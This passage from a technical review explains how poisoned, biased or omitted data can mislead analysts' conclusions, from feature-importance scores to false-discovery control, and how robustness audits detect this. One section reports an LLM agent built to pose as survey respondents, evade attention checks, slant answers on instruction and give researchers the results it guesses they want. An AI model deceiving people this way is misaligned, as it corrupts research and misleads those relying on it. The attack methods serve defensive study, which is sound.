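The first route is to poison the training data. Suppose the attacker adds 31 false patients with diabetes, no infection and a stay of 100 days. They raise the average stay in that group from 10 days to about 20, and a model that fits each group separately will predict about 20 days for it. If the analyst also computes the scores on the poisoned table, all three scores are about as high for diabetes as for infection.

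On the second route, the model stays fixed and the attacker changes the data used to compute the score. The partial dependence of infection rises by 28 days instead of 20 if 90% of the patients in that data have diabetes, and by 12 days if 10% do. The model's predictions don't change, so no test of its accuracy on other data would reveal the attack.

### Bending a partial dependence curve without touching the model

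Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) study the second route in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*. Their attacker is typically a model's developer, who gives an auditor a doctored dataset to hide what the model does. The attacker edits values in existing records instead of adding new ones, and never edits the column of the feature the auditor is examining.

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a curve and searches for the dataset that minimises the mean squared distance between that curve and the partial dependence. In what the paper calls a robustness check, the search instead maximises the distance from the original curve. The paper first subtracts each curve's average, because otherwise the search tends to shift the whole curve up or down without changing its shape.

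For neural networks, the search can use gradients to adjust many cells of the table at once, as the attack on the malware detector did. The other search method is a genetic algorithm, which needs only the model's predictions. It keeps a population of altered copies of the dataset, swaps columns between them, adds random noise, and mostly retains the copies closest to the goal.

One of the two test datasets is synthetic, with an outcome that includes the term $10\sin(\pi x_1 x_2)$. The attack on $x_1$ can work because this term makes the shape of the curve for $x_1$ depend on $x_2$. If $x_2$ is 0.5 in every record, the curve climbs from 0 to 10 as $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1. If $x_2$ is 1, the curve climbs to 10 and comes back down to 0. In a model without such interactions, changing the other features can only shift the curve vertically.

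The other dataset describes heart patients, and the attack targeted the curve for age. The next table gives the average results of the genetic search in the robustness check. The last column is the square root of the squared distance, which is a typical gap between the two curves in predicted probability, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Squared distance (millionths) | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
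| Linear model | 2 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 20 | 0.004 |
| Boosted trees | 77 | 0.009 |
| Nearest neighbours | 133 | 0.012 |
| Support vector machine | 451 | 0.021 |
| Neural network | 501 | 0.022 |
| Decision tree | 798 | 0.028 |

These gaps are small, at most about three percentage points, but model complexity mattered a lot. The squared distance rose from one millionth with 10 boosted trees to 321 with 320 trees. For random forests, it fell from 62 to 13 as the number of trees grew, probably because averaging more trees smooths the predictions. Adding eight columns of noise to the heart data before training made a neural network with three layers of 32 neurons more than five times as vulnerable to the gradient search.

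Targeted attacks produced more striking plots. For a support vector machine, one altered dataset brought the partial dependence for sex to about 0.5, which hid the model's reliance on sex, and another brought it to about 0.7, which would make an auditor suspicious. The attack changed only three of the 13 features. Baniecki and colleagues describe the change to the data as slight, because the average distance between the features' old and new distributions was only about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. If that average includes the ten unchanged features, the three altered ones moved about four times that distance on average.

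The attacker here can rewrite every record, and so has much more power than a contributor to a pooled dataset. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on how far partial dependence can move when the model stays fixed. The limit is proportional to the total variation distance between the old and new data, which is the share of records someone would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. For predicted probabilities, the limit equals that share. If 5% of the records are false, no point on the curve can move by more than 0.05, but least-squares coefficients have no such limit.

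An attacker who controls the whole sample can still badly mislead the auditor. For example, a model might predict 1 when two features have the same sign and 0 otherwise. If the second feature is spread evenly from −1 to 1, the partial dependence curve of the first is flat at 0.5, as though the first had no effect. If the second is spread evenly from −1 to 3, the curve jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 as the first feature turns positive.

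Shapley values have the same weakness because they compare a prediction with an average over background records. In the hospital example, infection's share for the patient with both conditions drops from 12.5 days to 2.5 if 90% of the background patients have an infection instead of 50%. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that leaves the model unchanged and selects a biased sample of genuine background records. The attack reduced the importance of a sensitive feature in a fairness audit without being detected.

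Permutation importance also depends on the recorded outcomes, and it squares the errors, so a single record can change a score substantially. Adding one patient with both diabetes and infection and a stay of 1,000 days raises infection's score from 250 to about 279. Giving the same stay to a patient with diabetes but no infection lowers the score from 250 to about 221.

An owner who controls the model has a third option, which requires no false data. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) describes how to alter a model so that its partial dependence plots look harmless, and argues that the method could extend to permutation importance. An insurer, for example, might use an altered model to appear to comply with California's car insurance rules, which require three mandatory factors to carry more weight in pricing than any optional factor.

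### Adding training records to change one explanation

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Outcome Interpretations of Predictive Models* (Zhang, Gao and Su, 2021) describes an attacker who adds records to a neural network's training data to change the explanation of one chosen case, while the network still classifies that case correctly. For instance, the network might diagnose a scan correctly, but the explanation would highlight the wrong area.

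They attack two scores for individual predictions. The gradient score measures how much the predicted probability responds to a small change in each feature. Class activation mapping adds up the activity in the network's last layers, weighted by how much it contributes to the predicted class. Neither score is a Shapley value or a partial dependence curve.

The attacker starts from copies of the chosen case $T$, or from training records of the same class, and alters them slightly. Each poisoning record $P$ should minimise

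$$\|G(T) - G^*\|^2 + \lambda_1 \|P - T\|^2 + \lambda_2 L(T),$$

where $G(T)$ is the explanation of the chosen case after training and $G^*$ is the one the attacker wants. The second term keeps the poisoning record close to the chosen case, where it has the most influence. The third is the classification error on the chosen case.

Like the other attacks on training data, this is a two-level problem, and a neural network has no update formula to remove the inner level. Zhang and colleagues repeat three steps. First, they calculate the small change in the network's weights that would bring the explanation closer to the target. Then they adjust the poisoning records so that the changed weights fit the training data better than the current ones. Finally, they run one ordinary training step on the network. To keep the records from depending on one training run, they average the adjustments over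 several networks with different random starting weights.

The tests used 20,580 photographs of dogs and the medical records of 9,703 women aged 65 or over, with ten target cases from each dataset. The comparison method blends the target case with training records whose explanations already resemble the desired one. The overlap in the table is the number of features highlighted in both the actual and desired explanations, divided by the number highlighted in either.

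| Data and score | Distance from desired explanation: blended | Designed | Overlap: blended | Designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, gradient | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Dogs, class activation | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Fractures, gradient | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Fractures, class activation | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

The designed records did clearly better, but they gave the attacker only loose control over the explanations. If both explanations highlight equally many features, an overlap of 0.40 means 57% of the features match, and 0.08 means only 15%. The paper doesn't report distances for networks trained on clean data, so it's hard to say how far the explanations moved. It also doesn't report accuracy figures to confirm that the networks still classified well.

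The attack also requires a lot of knowledge and data. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network and its parameters, and they typically needed poisoning records amounting to less than 10% of the training data. On the fracture data, 10% is about 870 false patients to change the explanation of a single case. They didn't test whether such records would also change the ranking of features over all patients.

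### Making the suggested remedy more expensive

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change to get a different outcome. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that the model would have approved the loan if her income had been £3,000 higher. In *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poison the training data to make the required changes larger.

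The attacker takes data from rejected applicants close to the model's decision boundary, changes it just enough to cross the boundary, labels it as rejected and adds it to the training data. Retraining moves the boundary further away, so applicants have to change more to get approval. The attacker needs only the model's predictions and a program that generates counterfactuals.

The experiments covered credit, diabetes and crime data, with support vector machines, random forests and neural networks. When counterfactuals came from the nearest real record with a better outcome, 10% poisoning raised the required change in all nine combinations of dataset and model. A method that looks for realistic paths to a better outcome was less affected, and in three of the nine combinations the required change fell slightly even with 40% poisoning. Accuracy dropped as the attacker added more records. Two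 standard outlier detectors found a smaller share of the false records than random guessing would have.

Artelt and colleagues mistakenly say that the earlier attack on partial dependence alters the training data. The model in that attack never changes, so an auditor can defeat the attack by computing the curve on data from another source. That wouldn't help against a model whose training data were poisoned.

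### High scores for unrelated features on clean data

Importance scores often put unexpected features at the top of a ranking when nobody has tampered with anything, so such a feature does not by itself show that there was an attack.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a simple example with two features:

$$X_1 = Y - X_2$$

The second feature, $X_2$, is independent of the outcome $Y$ but affects $X_1$, so the best model adds the two features, which recovers $Y$ exactly. Both features get a coefficient of 1, and the partial dependence of $X_2$ is a steep straight line, even though $X_2$ alone is no help in predicting $Y$.

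Features like $X_2$ are called suppressor variables, because the model uses them to suppress noise in other features. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure has a baseline that changes with age, so a good model corrects for age, and age gets a high score. (A suppressor isn't irrelevant in the sense used so far, since it does improve the prediction once the other features are known. The mistake is to conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease.)

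In a second example, the first feature is the outcome, coded as −1 or 1, plus noise, and the second is only noise that is correlated with the first feature's noise. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for the permutation importance of both. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the formulas give 1.91 for the first feature and 0.51 for the second, so a feature unrelated to the outcome scores about a quarter as much as the one that contains it.

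Shapley values can also give credit to a feature that is irrelevant once the others are known. In an example from *MinShap* (2026), $X_1$ influences $X_2$, which influences $X_3$, which influences the outcome, and each step adds noise of the same size. Once $X_3$ is known, the first two features don't improve the prediction. But a Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all orders in which the features can be added, including those in which $X_1$ or $X_2$ comes before $X_3$. The three features' shares of the explained variance are 11%, 28% and 61%, so the two irrelevant features together get 39%.

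Shapley values can even rank the feature that determines a single prediction below one that doesn't. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a tree that predicts 1 whenever the first feature is 1. Otherwise it predicts 1.5 or −0.5, depending on the second feature. When both features are 1, the first alone determines the prediction, yet its Shapley value is 0 and the second feature's is 0.25. Whether this is a flaw depends on the question. The second feature does raise the expected prediction when the first is unknown, but an analyst who wants to know what determined this prediction would get the wrong answer.

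When features are correlated, their importance ranking may depend on chance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can at once reflect the individual model, stay stable when the model is retrained, and always place one of two interchangeable features above the other. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. For boosted trees, their analysis implies that whichever of two correlated features the first tree splits on gets up to $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the other, where $\rho$ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the maximum is about five times. Averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models brought the rate of ranking reversals below 1%, but meant reporting some features as tied.

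Overfitting also causes false positives. According to *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026), SHAP scores for tree models can be biased towards uninformative features with many distinct values, which give a tree more places to split. *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (2026) proposes a significance test for features that an analyst picked for their high Shapley scores, since a high score may reflect only noise.

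A surprising score is therefore weak evidence of an attack. This also helps the attacker, because an analyst who knows about these problems will probably blame one of them for a false feature's high score.

### How much of the linear theory carries over

Leverage matters far less in decision trees than in least-squares regression, where an extreme feature value can tilt the whole model. A tree only checks whether a value is above or below a cut-off, so a false record with a value of 500 has no more effect than one just above the largest clean value. The false record also mainly affects predictions for the group it ends up in. In a group with 20 clean records, it moves the prediction by 1/21 of the difference between its outcome and their mean, so an extreme outcome can still do damage.

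Correlated features also make the importance scores of non-linear models vulnerable to poisoning. Suppose 1,000 clean records have two yes/no features that agree in 980 cases, for a correlation of 0.96. Of the other 20 records, ten have only the first feature and ten have only the second. The outcome is 10 when the first feature is 1 and 0 otherwise, so the second is irrelevant. The attacker adds 11 records with only the first feature and an outcome of 0, and 11 with only the second and an outcome of 10.

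After the attack, a tree that fits each of the four combinations separately predicts 4.8 for records with only the first feature and 5.2 for those with only the second. Partial dependence used to rise by 10 for the first feature and by 0 for the second. Now it rises by 4.8 and 5.2, so the irrelevant feature ranks first. Least squares on the same 1,022 records gives coefficients exactly equal to these increases. On the clean records, the tree's $R^2$ falls by only 0.022.

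Partial dependence is easy to shift here because half of its average comes from combinations that are rare in the data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) criticises permutation importance for a related reason. Shuffling one column creates records unlike any in the training data, such as a toddler's age with an adult's weight, and the model has to extrapolate. The paper proposes alternatives that restrict or avoid such combinations. An attacker can exploit these sparse regions because a few false records can determine the model's predictions there, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere.

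Published experiments from 2025 and 2026 that add records to inflate a chosen feature's importance score in a tree ensemble or neural network seem to be very rare. Most of the recent poisoning experiments on these models measure performance instead. For example, *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) retrains random forests, boosted trees and neural networks on poisoned data and reports how much worse they perform. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) measures accuracy and the success of hidden triggers in random forests and two linear classifiers.

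Asadi, Rădulescu and Nowé (2025) measured Shapley values in *Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms*. They trained a random forest to predict how a group of drones would team up, then added false location data. The average effects of the features didn't differ significantly from the clean model's at 20% poisoning (p = 0.26), but did at 30% and 40%. By 40%, accuracy had fallen from 91% to 63%. These results are weak evidence of what a careful attacker could do with fewer records, because the attack didn't try to promote any particular feature.

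*Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) comes closer to promoting a chosen feature. The attack adds records whose outcome always matches the person's gender. Their other features are copied from real people for whom a stand-in model predicts the opposite outcome. With as many added records as clean ones, the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions from a decision tree grew by 58 to 78 percentage points on three datasets, and accuracy fell by 20 to 31 points. Gender would presumably get a high importance score in such a model, but Chan and Tong measured only accuracy and the gaps in outcomes. To promote a feature without being noticed, an attacker would have to add far fewer records and reduce accuracy much less. It remains unclear how few records would be enough for tree ensembles and neural networks.

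## What happens to scientific and business conclusions

A false coefficient does no harm until someone acts on it. How long people keep relying on it after that depends mainly on where the next data come from. Many analysts test a model on a random split of the same data, which can't catch this kind of error.

### Why a random test split doesn't help

The analyst sets aside a random test set, perhaps a fifth of the records, fits the model to the rest, and measures how well it predicts the test set. If an attacker has added false records to the file, they make up about the same share of the test set as of the training set.

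This example makes the earlier attack with ten mild records ten times larger, so that chance has little effect. The data now contain 1,000 clean records and 100 added records of the form (0, 2, 2), and the irrelevant feature again gets a coefficient of 0.29. The table gives the model's mean squared error with and without that feature.

| Test records | Error without the false feature | Error with it |
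|---|---|---|
| Random split of the poisoned file | 1.27 | 1.17 |
| Clean records from another source | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Including the false feature lowers the error by 8% on the random split, which gives the analyst a good reason to keep it, but raises the error by 8% on clean records. Cross-validation on the poisoned file leads to the same wrong conclusion. A useful holdout has to come from a source the attacker couldn't reach, because a second sample from the same survey panel or data vendor may well contain more of the attacker's records.

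### Four decisions that rest on a coefficient

Suppose a journal publishes the original version of this result, with 100 clean records, ten false ones and a t-statistic of 3.1. A colleague who downloads the data and reruns the code will get the same numbers. But a replication on 100 new patients would give a coefficient of around zero with a standard error of 0.10, nearly three standard errors below the published value. Readers would probably still attribute the failure to chance or to differences between the patients, since findings from clean data often fail to replicate too.

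A drug dose gets tested sooner. In the children's warfarin equation, a child 110 cm tall with neither gene variant needs 2.51 mg a day. If poisoning gave an irrelevant yes/no feature a coefficient of 0.3, a child like this who had the feature would start on a dose 12% too high. Doctors check warfarin's effect with repeated blood tests and adjust the dose, so they would correct most of these errors patient by patient. However, each clinic would see only a few patients who needed less than the equation predicted, so someone would have to pool corrections across clinics to trace them to one coefficient. A trial that randomly assigned patients to dosing with or without the feature would test the coefficient directly.

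The published attacks on warfarin models, including the 2018 experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, targeted the models' predictions. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) reports that adding 2% false records increased a dosing model's mean squared error by half. This shows that a few false records can make doses wrong, but not that they can make doctors believe in the wrong cause.

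An insurer can detect a price that is too low more easily than one that is too high. Suppose poisoned data make drivers with a certain car alarm look safer, and the insurer gives them a 10% discount. They still claim as often as before, so the insurer collects £900 for cover that costs it £1,000. It can find the loss in its own claims records if someone compares drivers with and without the alarm. If the false coefficient instead raises a group's price, many of those drivers will go to a competitor, and the insurer will have few claims to show that it overcharged them.

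Advertising budgets get the least feedback, because a company never observes what its sales would have been without the advertisements. If it moves money into a channel that the poisoning made look more effective, and sales rise for some other reason, the channel may get the credit. New data can also appear to confirm the mistake. For instance, if a company spends more on its favourite channel before Christmas, spending and sales will rise together. The company can test the channel by switching it off in randomly chosen regions and comparing sales there with sales elsewhere. That comparison doesn't use the poisoned file, as long as the sales figures come from the company's own tills and not from whoever sells the advertising.

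### Screens of thousands of genes

Researchers who don't know which genes matter often test each one separately. With 1,000 irrelevant genes and a threshold of 0.05, about 50 would pass by chance. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported:

1. Sort the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest p-value is at most $iq/N$, where $q$ is the share of false findings the researchers will tolerate.
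3. Report the $i$ genes with the smallest p-values.

If the p-values are independent, the false discovery rate is at most $q$. With 1,000 genes and $q = 0.1$, a single discovery must have a p-value of at most 0.0001, but if there are fifty discoveries, the largest p-value among them can be as high as 0.005. Each small p-value therefore makes it easier for others to count as discoveries.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (Chen, Szechtman and Seri, 2025) analyses an attacker who exploits the way the limit for each p-value rises with its rank. Suppose the two smallest p-values are 0.00015 and 0.00028, and all the others are large. Neither passes, because the limits for first and second place are 0.0001 and 0.0002. If the attacker changes the p-value of one irrelevant gene to almost zero, the other two move to second and third place, where the limits are 0.0002 and 0.0003,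 so all three pass.

In their simulations, 100 of the 1,000 tests had a real effect, which shifted the test statistic by either one or two standard deviations. With $q = 0.1$, the procedure keeps the false discovery rate at 0.09 when nobody interferes.

| p-values changed | False discovery rate, weak effects | False discovery rate, stronger effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
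| 10 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The 0.75 in the first row reflects a small number of false discoveries. When effects are weak, the procedure usually yields no discoveries, and the single change adds only 1.4 on average, so the researchers wrongly report one or two genes when they should have reported none. When effects are stronger, the list also contains real discoveries, and the attacker has to change ten p-values to bring the false share to about a third. A stricter $q$ doesn't help, because it leaves fewer real discoveries on the list, and Chen and colleagues found that the attack then raises the false discovery rate by more.

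They also tried the attack on real credit card payments, using a fraud detector that relies on the same procedure. Each test set had 1,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent. Changing 20 p-values raised the number of flagged payments from 58 to 89, and the average share of flagged payments that were false alarms from 9% to 31%.

The attacker in this analysis sees every p-value and knows which tests have no real effect. Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker who sees only the p-values would do nearly as well, since most tests in a large screen have no real effect.

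An attacker may need far fewer false records than the number of p-values to be changed, because each record enters every gene's test. In the 100-record example, the single record (0, 5, 20) gave the irrelevant feature a t-statistic of 4.4 and a p-value of about 0.00003. If researchers test 1,000 genes one at a time in regressions like that one, a single false patient with a value of 5 on ten irrelevant genes gives all ten that p-value. This is below the limit of 0.001 for ten discoveries, so all ten count as discoveries. Anyone who plotted the data would notice a patient five standard deviations out on ten unrelated genes, but with thousands of genes, researchers may not plot them all.

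### When the analyst is the attacker

An analyst can get a desired answer without false records. *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data* (Hu and Yang, 2026) studies analysts who search for an extra variable that reverses a coefficient's sign when added to the regression.

Suppose a feature $x$ is harmful, so its coefficient is positive, and the analyst adds a column $v$ that happens to be almost equal to $x + y$, where $y$ is the outcome. Then $y$ is almost exactly $v - x$, so the regression fits nearly perfectly and the coefficient of $x$ is close to −1. Hu and Yang prove that columns built on this principle can reverse any chosen set of signs without changing the others.

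A column like that contains the outcome, and a referee would probably object to it. The harder task is to find a suitable column among variables that already exist. With one original feature, the sign of its coefficient after adding $v$ is the sign of

$$r_{xy} - r_{xv}\,r_{vy},$$

where each $r$ is the correlation between two columns. If $x$ and $y$ have a correlation of 0.3, the analyst needs a column with a correlation of about 0.55 with both. Over 100 records, a column of pure noise typically has chance correlations of around 0.1, so a search through noise is nearly hopeless. Over 20 records, chance correlations of around 0.22 are typical, and large ones are much more common.

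The simulations show the same dependence on sample size. The imaginary analyst works for a food company whose product is harmful. Fat is also harmful, and the analyst wants a regression in which the product looks protective and fat still looks harmful. Hu and Yang searched 100 million columns of random noise for any that produced this result. With 20 records and weak effects, they found at least one such column for nearly every dataset. With 100 records and stronger effects, they found none unless the two original features were very highly correlated.

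Getting a significant result was much harder than reversing a sign. Even in the most favourable setting, the product's reversed coefficient was significant at the 10% level in about half a percent of the successful reversals. With 100 records, the figure was zero to three decimal places. Hu and Yang also prove that an analyst with an unlimited supply of sufficiently varied columns will eventually find one that gives both the desired signs and significance. With noise columns and ordinary sample sizes, however, the analyst would need far more than 100 million columns.

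Real variables work better for this because many of them are correlated. Hu and Yang used measurements of gene activity in the eyes of 120 rats and fitted a regression with 17 genetic probes as features. One probe had a coefficient of −0.018, with a standard error of 0.119. After searching 19,007 other probes, they found that adding one of them changed this coefficient to 0.214, with a standard error of 0.128. The sign reversed, but this example doesn't overturn a firm result, because the coefficient was practically zero before and barely significant at the 10% level after. They report that many other columns, often thousands, also worked, even when the model already included all 24 probes that earlier research had linked to the gene of interest.

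The added probe was itself highly significant, and a standard criterion for comparing models favoured including it. Adding false rows usually makes a linear model fit worse, but adding a column can never lower its $R^2$ on the same records. Every record also stays genuine, so an audit of the data would find nothing wrong.

On the other hand, an outsider who contributes records can't choose the analyst's columns, and the analyst has to name the added variable in the paper. A reader can ask why it's there and what the result is without it. (There may be a good answer, for instance that it is a suppressor variable.)

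Hu and Yang suggest checking how often standard selection methods pick the suspicious variable. In the rat data, LASSO and two related methods never picked any of the added probes for that example in 50 repetitions. Hu and Yang consider replication on independent data a more direct test, because a variable that worked through chance correlations in one sample is unlikely to work in another.

### Hiding values instead of adding records

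Some sensors and laboratories digitally sign their data so that nobody can forge or alter a record unnoticed. An attacker who passes on the signed data can still leave values out. In *Deception by Omission*, Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues (2023) use such omissions to mislead causal structure learning, a family of methods that estimate which variables cause which and draw the result as a diagram of arrows.

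Omitting data works much better against weak correlations than strong ones. Suppose that among 1,000 people, 275 have both an exposure and a disease, 275 have neither, 225 have only the exposure and 225 have only the disease. The correlation is 0.1, with a p-value below 0.002. If an attacker hides the values for 50 people who have both and 50 who have neither, each group has 225 people left and the correlation is exactly zero. If the correlation were 0.6, the attacker would have to hide the values for 600 of the 1,000 people.

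Koyuncu and colleagues generalise this. The attacker first picks a false model that lacks the unwanted arrow but otherwise stays as close as possible to the real one. The attacker leaves each record's values visible with a probability proportional to how much more likely they are under the false model than under the real one. The visible data look as if they came from the false model, so an analyst who assumes that the missing values are harmless will learn the false diagram. In a second version, a neural network learns which values to hide while keeping the number of gaps low.

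In a simulation with three variables, the neural network hid 27% of all values, and the targeted arrow disappeared in every run, whichever learning method the analyst used. Hiding the same amount at random never removed it. The results were less clear on a real dataset of 853 records and 11 variables from a biological signalling system. The attack hid about half of the values in three columns and removed the arrow in 70% to 100% of runs, depending on the analyst's method. Hiding values at random removed it in 15% to 100% of runs. With one method, both removed it every time, so choosing the values carefully made no difference. Many analysts would also hesitate to draw any arrows if half the values in a column were missing.

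The same group then attacked ordinary regression, which requires hiding far fewer values. In *Exploiting the Data Gap* (Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues, 2024), the attacker hides values of a single feature to make it look irrelevant. The analyst either drops incomplete records or fills the gaps, for example with the feature's average. Suppose an analyst uses income to predict house prices, and the attacker hides incomes mainly in rich districts with expensive houses. If the analyst fills the gaps with the average income, the link between income and prices weakens.

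Koyuncu and colleagues chose one highly significant feature in each of four datasets, including income in California housing data and alcohol in wine quality data, and tried to make it lose its significance by hiding some of its values. They usually had to hide between 4.5% and 18.1% of the values, although one attack on the housing data required hiding 40.2%. The attack worked every time when the attacker knew how the analyst would handle the missing values, while hiding values at random never worked.

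Predictions can survive such an attack almost intact. In an illustration with two features, hiding 8.4% of one feature's values brought its p-value to 0.688, while accuracy fell only from 83.6% to 83.1%. A more elaborate way of filling gaps, called multiple imputation by chained equations, held up best, but it failed on two of the four datasets. The attacker needs the full data and the analyst's choice of model. Guessing how the analyst handles gaps may be easy, since Koyuncu and colleagues cite a handbook's claim that 99% of analysts assume, directly or indirectly, that gaps don't depend on the missing values. (Estimates of a treatment's effect are open to poisoning too, and *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) deals with how to audit them.)

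### What has happened in practice

There seems to be no publicly documented case, in science or business, of an outsider adding records to a dataset to make a chosen feature look important. The attacks on regression coefficients, LASSO and importance scores are all mathematical results or laboratory experiments. The lack of cases is only weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack would look like any other false finding, and a company that discovered one would have little reason to announce it.

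The documented manipulation of research results comes from insiders. An insider who can write or edit the whole table doesn't need the theory about attack budgets. Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist at Tilburg University, fabricated and manipulated data for several years. Hu and Yang write that one of his techniques was to include or exclude variables until a regression gave the outcome he wanted. They also cite Brian Wansink, formerly of Cornell University, for selective reporting and similar adjustments.

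Outsiders put false records into online surveys, usually to collect the payment for participating. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* describes people using bots to submit large numbers of responses while posing as many participants. These records can distort a survey's results, but the people who submit them generally don't care what it finds.

Language models have made it easier to submit records that do push results in one direction. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, used OpenAI's o4-mini model to build a program that fills in surveys as an invented person. It keeps its answers consistent with the person's age, income and education, and imitates human typing and mouse movements. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks.

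A short instruction to favour one party slanted the answers. Without it, 38.3% of the invented people preferred a Republican for president in 2028. With it, the share was 97.3% or 1%, depending on which party the instruction favoured, while the party affiliations they reported stayed about the same.

Westwood then calculated how many such respondents could have changed the results of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents. Between 10 and 52 would have put the other candidate ahead, and between 55 and 97 would have given that candidate a lead beyond the margin of error. The numbers are small because the race was close. A one-point lead in a poll of 1,600 is 16 people, so 17 false supporters of the other candidate would reverse it.

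This is a calculation, not an attack on a real poll, and it concerns an average. The same respondents could also create a false relationship between two answers. Suppose 1,500 real people answer a survey, half of them own a dog, and half of each group supports some policy. If an attacker adds 40 false dog owners who all support the policy and 40 false non-owners who all oppose it, 5% of the records are false. Support is then five points higher among dog owners, with a p-value of about 0.04, so dog ownership looks relevant.

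A false finding could arise even without a malicious instruction. Westwood repeated an experiment on whether Americans are less willing to support an attack on a country if it is a democracy. The program acting as a respondent correctly guessed the study's purpose in 84.7% of runs with one version of the question and 96.3% with the other. Westwood warns that such respondents can give researchers the result they appear to want.

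Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than operating many believable accounts on a platform that tracks its members' devices and behaviour over time. They also point out that Westwood withheld the code, so others can't check the main results. The journal rejected their reply, and one author works for the survey platform Prolific, but the objection about accounts is fair. Westwood also says that an attacker would have to create accounts and get selected for the survey, and that polls that recruit by postal address are probably immune.

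Later work has estimated how common AI respondents are. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried their detection tests on 211 people in person, of whom 2.4% failed at least one of the five most effective tests. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, accessed through CloudResearch. A failed test doesn't prove that an AI agent answered, because people who paste in text can fail too. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question.

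Zhang and colleagues also found a false difference in their own data. When they asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, the average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person, a highly significant difference. After they removed the responses that failed the tests, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and the difference was no longer significant. A smaller sample also makes significance harder to reach, but the gap itself shrank by three quarters. This question was unusually likely to show the effect, since people who use AI to answer surveys presumably object to it less. Nobody planted these records to change the result, but a researcher who kept them would have reported a difference between the groups that was mostly due to suspect responses.

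One agent in the study passed every test its designer tried to beat. The designer knew all the tests in advance and could practise on the survey, and each completed survey cost $6.23, against a fee of $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent is too slow and expensive to make money from surveys, but someone who wants to change a conclusion doesn't need to make a profit. At that price, the 80 false respondents in the dog example would cost about $500, plus whatever it takes to get 80 accounts past the platform's checks.

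## Measuring how few records a result depends on

The dog-owner survey in the last section had 1,500 real respondents and 80 false ones, and support for the policy came out five points higher among dog owners. A reader who downloads the 1,580 records can't tell which ones are false, but she can work out how few of them the result depends on. This calculation is called a robustness audit, a search for the smallest number of records whose removal or addition would overturn a result.

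With one yes/no feature and a yes/no outcome, simple arithmetic is enough to find how few records a result depends on. Deleting dog owners who support the policy is one of the most efficient ways to shrink the difference in support between dog owners and everyone else. After three deletions the p-value is above 0.05, and after 77 the difference has the opposite sign. With several features, the analyst needs a method for deciding which records to delete.

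### Approximating the effect of deletions

Trying every subset is hopeless. A table of 400 records has more than a billion subsets of four, and at one second per regression it would take over 33 years to test them all. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, replace the search with an approximation:

1. Give every record a weight of 1, so that deleting a record means changing its weight to 0.
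2. For each record, calculate how fast the result changes as its weight changes. This rate is the record's influence score.
3. Sort the scores and add them up, starting with the most influential record, until the predicted change is big enough to overturn the result.
4. Delete those records and refit the model to check.

For coefficient $j$ in a least-squares regression, the score is

$$\psi_i = (A x_i)_j \, r_i,$$

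where $r_i$ is the record's residual and $A$ is the inverse of $X'X$, as in the update formula for an added record. To audit significance instead of the sign, the analyst tracks the end of the confidence interval nearest to zero instead of the coefficient.

The approximation ignores how deletions change $A$. In the 100-record example, ten added records of the form (0, 2, 2) gave the irrelevant feature a coefficient of 0.29. Each has a residual of 1.43 and the feature's sum of squares is 140, so each score is $2 \times 1.43/140 \approx 0.020$. The ten scores add up to a predicted drop of 0.20 in the coefficient if all ten records are deleted, but the actual drop would be 0.29. Without the refit in step 4, the analyst would think the result more robust than it is.

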